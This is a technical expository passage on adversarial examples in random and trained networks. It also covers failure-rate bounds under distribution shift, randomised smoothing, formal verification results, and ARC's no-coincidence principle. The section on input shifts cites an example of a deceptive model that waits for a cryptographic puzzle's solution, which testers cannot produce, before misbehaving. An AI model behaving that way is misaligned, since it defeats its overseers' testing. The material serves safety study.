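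Because the 2026 theorem covers the whole function at once, it also applies to the worst input. The leading exponent for an output of s√n or more anywhere in the set equals the exponent at the single input where such an output is most likely. The two are equal because the input dimension stays fixed as n grows, so the logarithm of the size of a covering net also stays fixed while the tail exponent grows with n. The theorem does not cover the many real networks whose input dimensions are comparable to their widths.

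### How depth makes different inputs look alike

The same conditioning argument shows how the outputs on two inputs are related. Given the last hidden layer's values on x and on y, the two outputs are jointly Gaussian, and their correlation is the cosine of the angle between those two lists of values. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, state how a ReLU layer changes this angle on average. If the angle is θ before the layer, its cosine afterwards is

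(sin θ)/π + (1 - θ/π) cos θ.

This is always larger than cos θ unless θ is zero, so every layer reduces the angle between the two inputs. Part of the reason is that ReLU never produces negative values, so any two lists of outputs are at most 90 degrees apart. Applying the formula repeatedly, starting with two inputs at right angles, gives the figures below, which hold for very wide layers. The last column uses the fact that two Gaussians with mean zero and correlation cos θ have opposite signs with probability θ/π.

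| Hidden ReLU layers | Correlation of the two outputs | Chance of opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 2.7% |

A network with random weights and a hundred hidden layers gives outputs of opposite sign on two unrelated inputs less than 3% of the time, so it is not much of a coincidence if both outputs are positive.

Bartlett and colleagues extend this from pairs to every input at once. They consider a ReLU network with at least d^3 extremely wide hidden layers. With probability at least 0.9 over the weights, the outputs on any two inputs of length 1 differ by at most a fraction C√((ln d)/d) of their size, where C is a constant. For large d, the output then has the same sign on every input of that length. The signs on a million such inputs therefore all agree with probability at least 0.9, whereas a million independent fair coin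 tosses would all agree with probability 2^-999,999.

For d = 100, the theorem requires a million layers, each with at least 10^160 neurons, and d must also be "sufficiently large". The table is a better guide to networks that people could build, and it shows a strong effect at a hundred layers.

### Why a small step can flip the sign

At moderate depth, random networks are instead very sensitive to small changes in the input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the network gives a different answer, which in this setting means that its output changes sign.

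The linear function f(w, x) = w·x, with d Gaussian weights of variance 1/d as before, shows why they exist. On any fixed x of length √d, the output is a standard Gaussian, so it is usually between -2 and 2. Because w has length about 1, moving x a distance r along or against w changes the output by about r. A step of length 2 in the right direction therefore flips the sign about 95% of the time, and a step of length 1 does so about two times in three.

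The input has length √d, which is 100 for d = 10,000, so a step of length 1 changes it by 1%. If the original coordinates are all +1 or -1, each moves by about 0.01. A step of the same length in a random direction would typically change the output by only 0.01, because it would be almost perpendicular to w. The sensitivity comes from thousands of tiny changes that all push the output the same way.

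For a network, the gradient replaces w. It is the vector of rates at which the output changes with each coordinate of the input. In the two-layer network of Bubeck and colleagues, both the output and the length of the gradient are of order 1, whatever d and k are. With ReLU, the gradient's length is about 0.71, the same as the output's standard deviation, so a unit step along the gradient moves the output by about one standard deviation.

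This reasoning works only if the gradient stays nearly constant along the step. A ReLU neuron changes the gradient only when its input changes sign. For d = 10,000, a fixed step of length 1 at right angles to x turns the input vector by 0.01 radians, which switches about 0.3% of the neurons. But the attacker's step depends on the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues apply a union bound over a covering net of possible steps to show that the gradient changes little along any of them. Here the union bound helps to prove that bad inputs exist, because concentration makes the network almost linear near x, and an almost linear function is easy to attack.

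### Which random networks have adversarial examples

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first of these results, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed non-zero input, following the gradient for a distance of about 1/√d times the input's length, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with probability approaching 1 over the weights.

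The theorem applies to one input at a time, but Markov's inequality extends it to most inputs from any distribution, for most weight draws. The argument doesn't cover every input, and some may have unusually large outputs that a short step cannot reverse.

Bubeck and colleagues proved the two-layer case without requiring shrinking layers, and showed that a single step along the gradient is enough to flip the output's sign. With ReLU, their proof requires a hidden layer somewhat wider than d but narrower than about exp(d^0.24). They also tested networks with one to six hidden layers, using 100 draws of the weights and 100 inputs for each draw. With one hidden layer, the search flipped the sign in every case once d and k were above 50. This alone is weak evidence that small perturbations are enough, because at d = 50 the search allowed steps longer than the input. More importantly, the average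 step needed stayed roughly constant as d grew, while the length of the inputs grew as √d.

Bartlett and colleagues proved the result for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided that the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. With probability at least 1 - δ, the relative size of the step is at most

c √(ln(1/δ)/d),

where c grows exponentially with the depth. Together with their theorem on very deep networks, this shows that sensitivity must eventually disappear as layers are added. How it declines in between was left open.

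*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) showed that exponentially wide networks are no safer, although the width limits in the earlier proofs had suggested they might be. The result has no upper limit on the width, covers almost any activation function in use, and also applies to the limiting Gaussian process. The proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not everywhere around x. Running the network on x reveals only the part of the first weight matrix that acts along x. The rest is still Gaussian and independent of what has been revealed, so it can be resampled, which makes the output at the end of the step easy to calculate.

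For two-layer networks with Lipschitz activation functions, Montanari and Wu also bound the chance that the attack fails. The bound includes terms that shrink as d^(-1/4), with unspecified constants. At d = 10,000, d^(-1/4) is still 0.1, so the theorem guarantees little. The evidence for adversarial examples at that size comes from the scaling argument and the experiments.

The same scale appears in trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell odd from even handwritten digits, with each image scaled to length 28, the square root of its pixel count, 784. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, they found an input within a few units of the image where the network's output changed sign.

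### How steep the network can be

The Lipschitz constant, the smallest valid Lipschitz bound, limits how short these steps can be. If the output on x is one standard deviation from zero, a step must be at least as long as one standard deviation divided by the Lipschitz constant to flip the sign.

*Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) determines this constant up to a fixed factor for wide ReLU networks without biases. With high probability, the steepest slope of a network with L hidden layers is of order √(ln(eL)), measured in units of the output's standard deviation on inputs of length √d. This grows slowly with depth, from 1 for one hidden layer to 2.4 for a hundred. Changing the output's sign at a typical input therefore takes a step of at least a constant times 1/√(d ln(eL)) of the input's length. At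 a fixed depth, this lower bound matches the size of the steps that the attacks use.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), proved an upper bound that grew exponentially with depth. The 2025 proof uses Dudley's inequality to get a much smaller bound, and Sudakov's inequality to show that the slow growth with depth actually occurs. With biases, the proven upper bound grows roughly as √L + √(ln N) for width N, so a gap remains. The sharp result also needs very wide networks, with a width of order 3 × 10^10 for d = 10,000 and ten hidden layers.

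A steep slope does not guarantee a sign flip. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant also applies to the very deep networks whose output is almost constant. Their output can change quickly over tiny distances, but these changes add up to little over longer ones.

### How far the output can go

With ReLU and one hidden layer, one direction works for nearly every input. Bubeck and colleagues note that the attack can use

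v = (a_1 w_1 + ... + a_k w_k)/√k,

which depends on the weights but not on x. The attacker only has to choose whether to move along v or against it. The input of length √d that points along v also shows how extreme the network can become. Every neuron's own weights are part of v, and this shifts each w_i·x slightly in the direction that raises the output. Added up over k neurons, these shifts contribute about √d/2. For d = 10,000 the output is then about 50, or roughly 70 standard deviations from zero. A Gaussian goes that far above its mean with probability of at most about exp(-2,500), but almost every draw of the weights has such an input.

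Inputs that produce less extreme outputs are much closer to ordinary inputs. Suppose misbehaviour means an output at least six standard deviations above zero. In a wide two-layer ReLU network, the probability of misbehaviour on a given input is about 10^-9. But each unit step along the gradient raises the output by about one standard deviation, and about 98% of inputs have outputs no lower than two standard deviations below zero. From these inputs, a step of about 8 units is enough. When d = 10,000, that is 8% of the input's length. A random network can therefore be almost certain to behave well on any input fixed in advance and still have bad inputs close to almost every input.

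## What does a failure rate on random inputs say about the worst input?

A trained network's weights are known and fixed, so the randomness in this section comes from the input, which is drawn from a stated distribution. The tail probability is the failure rate. The failure set is the set of inputs on which the network misbehaves, and a guarantee for all inputs means that this set is empty.

### The 1/N criterion

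Suppose the stated set contains N inputs, all equally likely. If the network misbehaves on k of them, its failure rate is exactly k/N, so a rate below 1/N means that there are no failures. For inputs of 100 bits, 1/N is about 8 × 10^-31. For prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is about 10^-4699.

To rule out any failure when the distribution is not uniform, the failure rate must be below the probability of the least likely input in the set. An input with probability zero adds nothing to the failure rate, so the rate gives no information about it. The Alignment Research Center notes that the uniform distribution avoids this problem because it includes any catastrophic inputs that exist. But the failures it includes may be highly unrealistic, and may be a small fraction of those that users would encounter.

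The criterion also needs a proven upper limit on the failure rate, not just a reasonable estimate. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, half of the functions in a family on N inputs never fail, each of the others fails on exactly one input, and telling the two kinds apart is computationally hard. For a function chosen at random from this family, a sensible estimate of the failure rate is 1/(2N), the average of 0 and 1/N. This estimate is below 1/N even though half of the functions have a failure.

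With real-valued inputs, even a failure rate of zero does not rule out failures, because a single point has probability zero. A version of the criterion still works for failures that persist under small changes to the input. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a cube with n coordinates between 0 and 1, and every failure persists when each coordinate changes by less than r. Each failure then lies in a region of failures with volume at least r^n, so a failure rate below r^n rules out all such failures. With 100 coordinates and r = 0.1, ruling them out this way requires a failure rate below 10^-100.

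### What clean tests can show

If the failure rate is q, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 - q)^n, which is at most exp(-nq). This bound falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in n tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For ten thousand tests, that limit is 0.03%, far below the two percentage points that Hoeffding's inequality gave for the same number of tests.

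Reaching 1/N this way would take about 3N tests. Testing each of the N inputs once would take only N tests and give a certain answer. Avoiding repeats helps little. If exactly one input is bad, n different tests find it with probability n/N, so a 95% chance of finding it requires testing 95% of all inputs. At a billion tests a second, testing every 100-bit input would take about 40 trillion years.

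### When the inputs change

A measured failure rate belongs to the distribution that produced it. Let D(x) be the probability of input x during testing, D'(x) its probability in use, and F the failure set. Then

failure rate in use = sum over x in F of D'(x) = sum over x in F of D(x) × (D'(x)/D(x)) ≤ R × (failure rate in testing),

where R is the largest value of D'(x)/D(x) over all inputs.

Suppose a million tests without a failure have put an upper bound of 3 × 10^-6 on a model's failure rate. The developer then releases the model in a new country, where no question is more than 50 times as common as it was in testing. The failure rate there is at most 1.5 × 10^-4, or 150 failures per million questions. It reaches this limit only if every question the model fails on became 50 times as common.

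When a few questions become vastly more common and the rest hardly change, R gives too pessimistic a limit. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality replaces it with M, the mean over the test distribution of the squared ratio:

failure rate in use ≤ √(M × failure rate in testing).

If R is a million, the first limit is 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If M is only 100, the second limit is 1.7%.

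Testers can also keep the ratio small by planning ahead. If they draw test inputs from an equal mixture of ten distributions, no input is more than ten times as likely under any one of the ten as under the mixture. The failure rate under each is then at most ten times the measured one. The Alignment Research Center suggests widening the training distribution with noise, which has a similar effect. For example, if testers flip each bit of a 100-bit input with probability 0.1, a particular input that differs from the original in ten bits has a probability of about 8 × 10^-15, which is about 10^16 times its probability under the uniform distribution.

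Plans of this kind fail against a user who searches for failures. Once the user finds a bad input x and sends it every time, the new distribution puts all its probability on x, and the ratio is 1/D(x). If the tests were uniform on 100-bit inputs, that ratio is 2^100. The distribution-shift bound multiplies it by the measured failure rate, so the bound is below 1 only if that rate is below 1/2^100, which is the 1/N criterion again. If the tests could never have produced x, the ratio is infinite. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a deceptive model that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which the testers cannot produce but the model expects someone to find eventually.

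### Why rare failures lie close to ordinary inputs

An attacker often must start from a typical input and change it only slightly. Whether a small change is enough to cause a failure depends on how far the failure set is from typical inputs. In high dimensions, a very small failure set can be close to most typical inputs.

Suppose the input has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates and the failure rate is Φ(a), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most t. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the main tool of *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), implies that the inputs within distance r of a failure have total probability at least Φ(a + r). This bound holds for any failure set, whatever network produced it.

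For a failure rate of 10^-6, a is -4.75, so at least half of all inputs lie within 4.75 standard deviations of a failure. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical input has length about 100, so this distance is less than 5% of its length. The percentage shrinks as the dimension d grows, because the distance stays the same while the length of a typical input grows as √d.

| Failure rate | Distance that reaches half of all inputs | Distance that reaches 99.9% |
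|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 10^-6 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| 10^-12 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| 10^-30 | 11.5 | 14.6 |

These are upper limits, and the failures may be closer. The limits are exact when the failure set is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Of all sets with a given probability, a half-space gains the least probability when we widen it by a fixed distance.

A concentration bound gives a slightly weaker limit. Let g(x) be the distance from x to the nearest failure. Moving x by r changes g by at most r, and any function with this property is sub-Gaussian under Gaussian inputs. If g has mean m, the probability that g is 0 is therefore at most exp(-m^2/2). Since g is 0 on every failure, that probability is at least the failure rate ε. So ε ≤ exp(-m^2/2), which means the mean distance is at most √(2 ln(1/ε)). For a failure rate of 10^-6, this is 5.3.

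The inequality also implies that half of all inputs can be more than 10 units from any failure only if the failure rate is at most 7.6 × 10^-24. In 10,000 dimensions, 10 units is about a tenth of an input's typical length. Testing could never confirm a rate that low, and even at that rate, the other half of the inputs might be within 10 units of a failure.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to every "concentrated" space of inputs. In such a space, any set containing at least half of the probability is close to nearly all points. If more than half of all points were far from every failure, nearly all points would be close to that group. Unless the failure rate is tiny, these would include some failures, which is a contradiction. At least half of all points must therefore be close to a failure, and applying the definition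 again to this half shows that nearly all points are.

One example is an input made of n independent parts, with distance measured by the number of parts that change. If the failure rate is ε, an extension of Hoeffding's inequality shows that the mean distance from a random input to the nearest failure is at most √(n ln(1/ε)/2). With a failure rate of 10^-6 and inputs of 10,000 bits, an attacker needs to change at most 263 bits on average, or 2.6%. For inputs of 100 bits the limit is 26, which is weak because two random inputs differ in only about 50 bits. For 1,000 independent tokens the limit is 83, but the tokens of real text are far from independent.

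Showing that a nearby failure exists does not show how to find one. For inputs with n independent parts, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that run in polynomial time if the failure rate is at least one over some polynomial in n. Testers could also find failures this frequent by sampling. The result does not cover a rate such as 2^-n, so failures that rare could be near typical inputs and still be infeasible to find.

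### Do trained networks behave this way?

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on data whose geometry is known exactly. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network classifies inputs by sphere. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones, 10 million from each sphere.

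A gradient-based search restricted to the correct sphere nevertheless found errors. They were on average 0.18 from the random points on the inner sphere where the search started, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Ten million tests without an error on the inner sphere only limit the error rate there to about 3 × 10^-7. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem for spheres implies that an error set of that size could be at most about 0.22 away on average, so errors at 0.18 are compatible with the test results.

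They also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and compared each network's error rate with its mean distance to an error. Where they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the maximum possible for that rate. This held even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. So the only way to push the errors substantially further away was to reduce the error rate.

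The failure set can also be empty, as it is for one version of a simpler network in the same paper. This network squares its hidden values instead of applying ReLU, and its decision depends on 500 coefficients that a reader can calculate from the weights. It makes no errors if and only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3^2 and 1. Training with a fresh supply of points put all 500 in this range. Training with only a million points left 325 outside it, yet 20 million random tests found no error. Gilmer and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 10^-20 for the version trained on a million points, but they use the central limit theorem, which is unreliable so far into the tail. Even if that estimate is wrong, errors must exist, because a single coefficient outside the range is enough to cause them.

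They also started the network at a setting with no errors and continued training. The average loss improved, but within 1,000 steps the network was making errors again. Training optimized average performance, even when this made the worst case worse.

The limit of 4.75 standard deviations assumes that inputs vary equally in all directions, which may not be true of real data. If one coordinate has standard deviation 10 and the others have standard deviation 1, a failure set with probability 10^-6 can be 47.5 units from half of the inputs. Images of handwritten digits also vary more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contains 1% of such images and lies at a mean distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network that they trained on the digits had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. The half-space contains a larger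 share of the images and is about five times as far away, so geometry does not explain why the network's errors were so close.

Later accounts are cautious for similar reasons. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that the isoperimetric arguments need both a non-zero test error and inputs that are concentrated within each class. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere result a warning about geometry, and suggests that real images may lie near a structured, lower-dimensional surface. On both readings, we can't infer how far away the failures are from a low failure rate alone.

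In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) get concentration from noise they add, so they need no assumptions about natural images. They fix one image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. Because only the noise is random, the isoperimetric inequality applies exactly to the noisy copies. If the network misclassifies a share μ of them, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most -σΦ^-1(μ).

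With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, which is more than 20 times that distance. Ford and colleagues measured the distances for five networks on two standard image collections and found them close to this limit.

The theorem is about noisy images, whereas an attacker usually starts from a clean one. For clean images, Ford and colleagues compared the networks with a linear model, whose failure set is a half-space. For most images, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to the linear model's prediction. In one example, the network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The linear model predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong class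 found an error at 0.024. A network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits was an exception, because it withstood small attacks better but did not improve under noise.

Developers can use this relationship to check proposed defences easily. If a defence moves errors further from noisy images, and the network was already close to the limit, then its error rate under noise must fall. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had since broken, and none had reduced errors under noise. These errors are hard to reduce. A network trained on noisy images with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its training images correctly under noise, but only 77.5% of new ones.

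### Using noise to certify one input

A half-space is also the worst case in randomised smoothing, a method that produces guarantees. The version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019 builds a new classifier from an existing one. Given an input x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate and returns the class that the original classifier is most likely to give. The weights and x are fixed, and only the noise is random.

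Suppose the original classifier gives a certain class with probability p > 1/2 under noise centred on x. An attacker now moves the centre by a distance r. The probability of that class falls the most if the noisy inputs that receive it form a half-space and the attacker moves directly away from it. In that case the boundary is sΦ^-1(p) from x, and the probability after the move is Φ(Φ^-1(p) - r/s). This stays above one half as long as

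r < sΦ^-1(p).

Within that radius, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change. With s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58.

The formula that gives Ford and colleagues' upper limit on the distance to an error also gives a lower limit for the smoothed classifier. If 1% of noisy copies fail, the median noisy copy is at most 2.33 noise standard deviations from an error of the original classifier, and the smoothed classifier is safe within that same distance of x. The certificate therefore does not cover attacks on the original network used without noise.

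The developer has to estimate p by sampling, which limits the certified radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is about 3.8s. With a million copies, the radius would rise only to about 4.3s. Much larger radii would require a lower bound on p closer to 1 than sampling can establish.

Each certificate also covers the neighbourhood of only one input. Covering a whole set would require certifying every point in a covering net. The union bound depended only on the logarithm of the net's size, but certification would require the developer to run the network on every point, which is impossible for the enormous nets needed in high dimensions.

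High dimensions cause another problem if the attacker may change every coordinate a little. A change of c in each of d coordinates has length c√d, so a certificate of radius r covers only changes of up to r/√d per coordinate. For Gaussian noise, p alone cannot guarantee more, since the half-space might face exactly in the direction of such a change. For an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, a barely visible change of up to 8/255 per value can have a total length of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous copies, certifying against it requires s to be at least 3.2. That is more than three times the full range of a pixel, and noise that strong would leave almost nothing of the image for the original classifier to recognise.

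### Proof without sampling

Deterministic verification does not rely on chance. A verifier takes a fixed network and a stated set of inputs, and tries either to prove that the network behaves properly on every input in the set or to find one on which it doesn't.

The simplest method follows a range of possible values through each layer. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs with weights of +1/√n or -1/√n, and each input can be off by at most e. In the worst case, every error has size e and the same sign as its weight, so the sum is off by e√n. If the errors were independent with mean zero and standard deviation e, they would mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum would be only e. The worst case is √n times larger than this, or 100 times larger for n = 10,000.

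An attacker can produce this worst case for a single neuron. But no input can be the worst case for every neuron in a layer, and simple ranges don't account for this. After two such layers, each with 10,000 neurons, the ranges allow an error of 10,000e. If the signs of the weights are random, each layer at most roughly doubles the length of the error vector. That length starts at no more than 100e, so after two layers no error can exceed about 400e. The ranges are already about 25 times too wide, and the gap grows with every layer.

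Better verifiers bound each neuron by linear functions of the input, which preserves some of the cancellation. When the bound is still too loose, they divide the problem into cases, for example by whether a particular ReLU neuron is active. The number of cases can double with each neuron they split. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combined these two methods and ran on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, each with a proof or a counterexample.

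The networks in the competition had between about 100 and 138 million parameters (adjustable constants). The winner's results on four groups of problems show that size alone did not determine how hard a problem was.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs to cover | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | a system's whole bounded range of states, in 2 to 6 dimensions | 12 of 12 |
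| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | stated regions in 5 dimensions | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | changes of up to 1/255 to every value in one image | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | small changes to between one pixel and all of them, in one image | 18 of 18 |

Only the control problems require a guarantee over the whole input space, and their networks are tiny. Each proof for the largest network covers a small neighbourhood of one image. The vision transformers are small but hard to verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of those problems, but that result needs checking. The designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose a faulty verifier. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other problems in the competition.

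Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. One classifies 57% of a standard set of small images correctly, and for 35% of the images the verifier α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 8/255 per value alters the correct answer. An ordinarily trained network that Ford and colleagues studied reached 95% accuracy on the same kind of images. Even for the six networks trained for verification, 5% of 60,000 verification problems were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. The 35% is an average over test images, so for any other image it is only a statistical prediction until someone runs the verifier on that image.

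Verification of language is at a much earlier stage. One group of problems in the competition uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a box around the lists for several rewordings of the sentence. Of 1,080 boxes, α,β-CROWN proved 418 safe and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box that need not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover only the small classifier, so they apply to a new rewording only if the language model maps it into the box, and the verifier does not check whether it does.

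## When is a deviation too large to be chance?

A verifier can prove that a network behaves well on a set of inputs without showing why. Researchers who want a reason can start from a property of the whole network, such as answering yes on 49% of all possible inputs, and ask whether chance could have produced it. A trained network's weights are fixed, so the chance has to come from a reference model, a probability distribution that represents networks without any relevant structure. In this section, the network, or a circuit that stands in for it, is therefore treated as random, and averages over inputs are exact averages over every possible input.

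### Counting networks instead of inputs

The union bound works over networks just as it does over inputs. Let p be the chance that a network drawn from the reference model has the property, and suppose that someone in effect chose the network from 2^b candidates. Then

Pr[at least one candidate has the property by chance] ≤ 2^b × p.

The exponent b is the number of bits of selection. If 2^b × p is far below 1, chance is an implausible explanation, however the choice was made. If this product is above 1, the bound gives no information.

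A developer who generates 1,000 random networks and keeps the most extreme one has applied about 10 bits of selection. Training applies much more selection, and it is not obvious how many networks it effectively chooses from, but that number cannot exceed the number of possible networks. With 10^12 parameters of 16 bits each, there are 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible networks, so b, the number of bits of selection, is at most 1.6 × 10^13. A bound that uses this maximum holds for any training method, and even for an opponent with unlimited computing power who picks the worst possible network.

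Suppose that each of these networks answers yes or no (1 or 0) on inputs of 100 bits. The simplest reference model is a random function, in which a separate fair coin toss decides the answer to each of the N = 2^100 inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average answer of one random function is d or more away from 0.5 with probability at most 2 exp(-2Nd^2). Multiplied by 2^b, this falls below 1 once d exceeds about

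√(b ln 2 / (2N)) ≈ 2 × 10^-9.

Selection can therefore move the average by only about two billionths. That is still 4.7 million standard deviations, because the average of 2^100 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 4.4 × 10^-16. So a deviation of a million standard deviations could result from selection alone, even though five would be enough to rule out chance in most sciences.

An average of 0.49 is about 2 × 10^13 standard deviations from 0.5. Selecting a random function with this average would take at least 3.7 × 10^26 bits, 23 trillion times as many as the parameters hold. If the network has this average, it is therefore not behaving like a selected random function.

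The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the extreme case of selection, in which every setting of the weights gives an unrelated random function and someone picks the function whose average is furthest from 0.5. The only explanation for that function's average is how the function was chosen.

The number of parameter bits may greatly overstate how many networks training could have selected from. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) points out that a short program and a random seed in principle determine AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set. If the program and seed fit into a million bits, the result is one of about 2^1,000,000 networks, however many parameters it has. In the example above, selection could then move the average by only about 5 × 10^-13. For a language model, the count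 would also have to include the bits in the training data.

### What a rejected reference model leaves open

Even after we rule out chance under one reference model, we don't know what structure explains the deviation, and it may be uninteresting. The Alignment Research Center uses the same averages, 0.5 expected and 0.49 observed on 100-bit inputs, to illustrate two possibilities. One is that parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs. For example, if one part checks that bits 1 and 2 are both 1, and another checks that bits 2 and 3 are both 1, both checks succeed on 1/8 of inputs, but treating them as independent gives 1/16.

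The other possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the answer. There are then only 1,024 separate coin tosses, and their average has a standard deviation of 0.016. An average of 0.49 or less occurs about a quarter of the time, so chance is enough to explain the deviation once we know that the other 90 bits do nothing. For the network with 10^12 parameters, selection could account for an average of 0.49 if the answer depends on 55 or fewer input bits, but not if it depends on more.

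Ordinary correlation between outputs on different inputs can have the same effect. In a wide random ReLU network with one hidden layer, the outputs on two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32. If we count a positive output as yes, the share of yes answers has a standard deviation of about 0.23 across draws of the weights. In about 97% of draws, the share is more than 0.01 away from 0.5. A share of 0.49 would therefore be unusually balanced for a random ReLU network, although it is practically impossible for a random function.

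Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which wide random networks do behave like random functions. Their networks have Gaussian weights and no biases, and the weights are scaled so that the variance stays the same from layer to layer. If two inputs have correlation k in one layer, their correlation in the next is

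mean of ψ(z_1)ψ(z_2) / mean of ψ(z)^2,

where ψ is the activation function, z is a standard Gaussian, and z_1 and z_2 are standard Gaussians with correlation k. When k = 0, this equals the square of the mean of ψ(z), divided by the mean of ψ(z)^2. For ReLU that is 1/π, the 0.32 above. It is zero only if ψ(z) has mean zero.

Dunbar and Aaronson prove that if ψ is nonlinear and has mean zero in this sense, the correlation between any two inputs shrinks exponentially with depth, unless one input is a multiple of the other. If the mean is not zero, the correlation settles at a positive value. The common activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve through the origin, meets both conditions, and so does ReLU minus the constant 1/√(2π). Subtracting this constant from every neuron changes which outcomes count as surprising, because two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5 have a correlation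 of about 0.90 after ten layers of ordinary ReLU, but only about 0.05 after ten layers of the shifted version.

The proof relies on an approximation for large widths. It also leaves the networks' outputs more dependent on one another than those of the random circuits described below. Dunbar and Aaronson say that matching those circuits may take exponentially wide networks.

### Gowers' no-coincidence principle

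The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked why mathematicians are often confident in statements that nobody has proved, such as the claim that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. As the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) presents it, his answer is the no-coincidence principle, which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Nobody has found any sign of a reason for some digits of π to appear more often than others, so mathematicians expect that none do.

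Suppose that 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s. If the digits were random, the chance of at least that many 3s would be below 10^-234. Someone could have searched through other patterns before noticing this one, but the pattern takes only a few dozen bits to describe, so the search can't account for such a large excess. According to the principle, there would be a reason for the extra 3s.

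We can have a good reason to expect a deviation without being able to prove that it exists. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have an informal explanation for this pattern, called Chebyshev's bias, but their proof of it assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about prime numbers.

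One objection to the principle is that most true statements about computations are arbitrary. If a long, randomly chosen program happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, there may be no explanation shorter than running it. Hilton replies by counting bits of selection, the number of bits needed to specify a possibility. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of coming true, around ten should, and none of them needs a reason. The principle covers only coincidences with a probability much lower than 2^-n, where n is the number of bits of selection.

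This answers the objection about arbitrary programs, since long descriptions allow plenty of selection. The union bound shows only that the reference model would almost never produce coincidences beyond the limit, not that such coincidences always have reasons. The claim that there is a compact reason inside the object goes further, and people disagree about it.

The Alignment Research Center wants the principle to apply to trained networks, which predict their training data far better than random networks do. Suppose a model with 1.6 × 10^13 bits of parameters was trained on 10^13 tokens and gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about 1,000 times the probability that a uniform guess would. The reference model shuffles these predicted probabilities among the tokens in the vocabulary, separately at each position. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the shuffled predictions do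 this well is at most about 2^(-10^14). Choosing the parameters to fit the data accounts for at most 16% of those 10^14 bits, so the model must contain structure that fits the text. But a model that used only token frequencies would also beat this reference model by a wide margin.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

To state the principle precisely, ARC replaced networks with Boolean circuits, which compute on bits using small components called gates. In a reversible circuit, each gate's output determines its input, so different inputs to the circuit always give different outputs.

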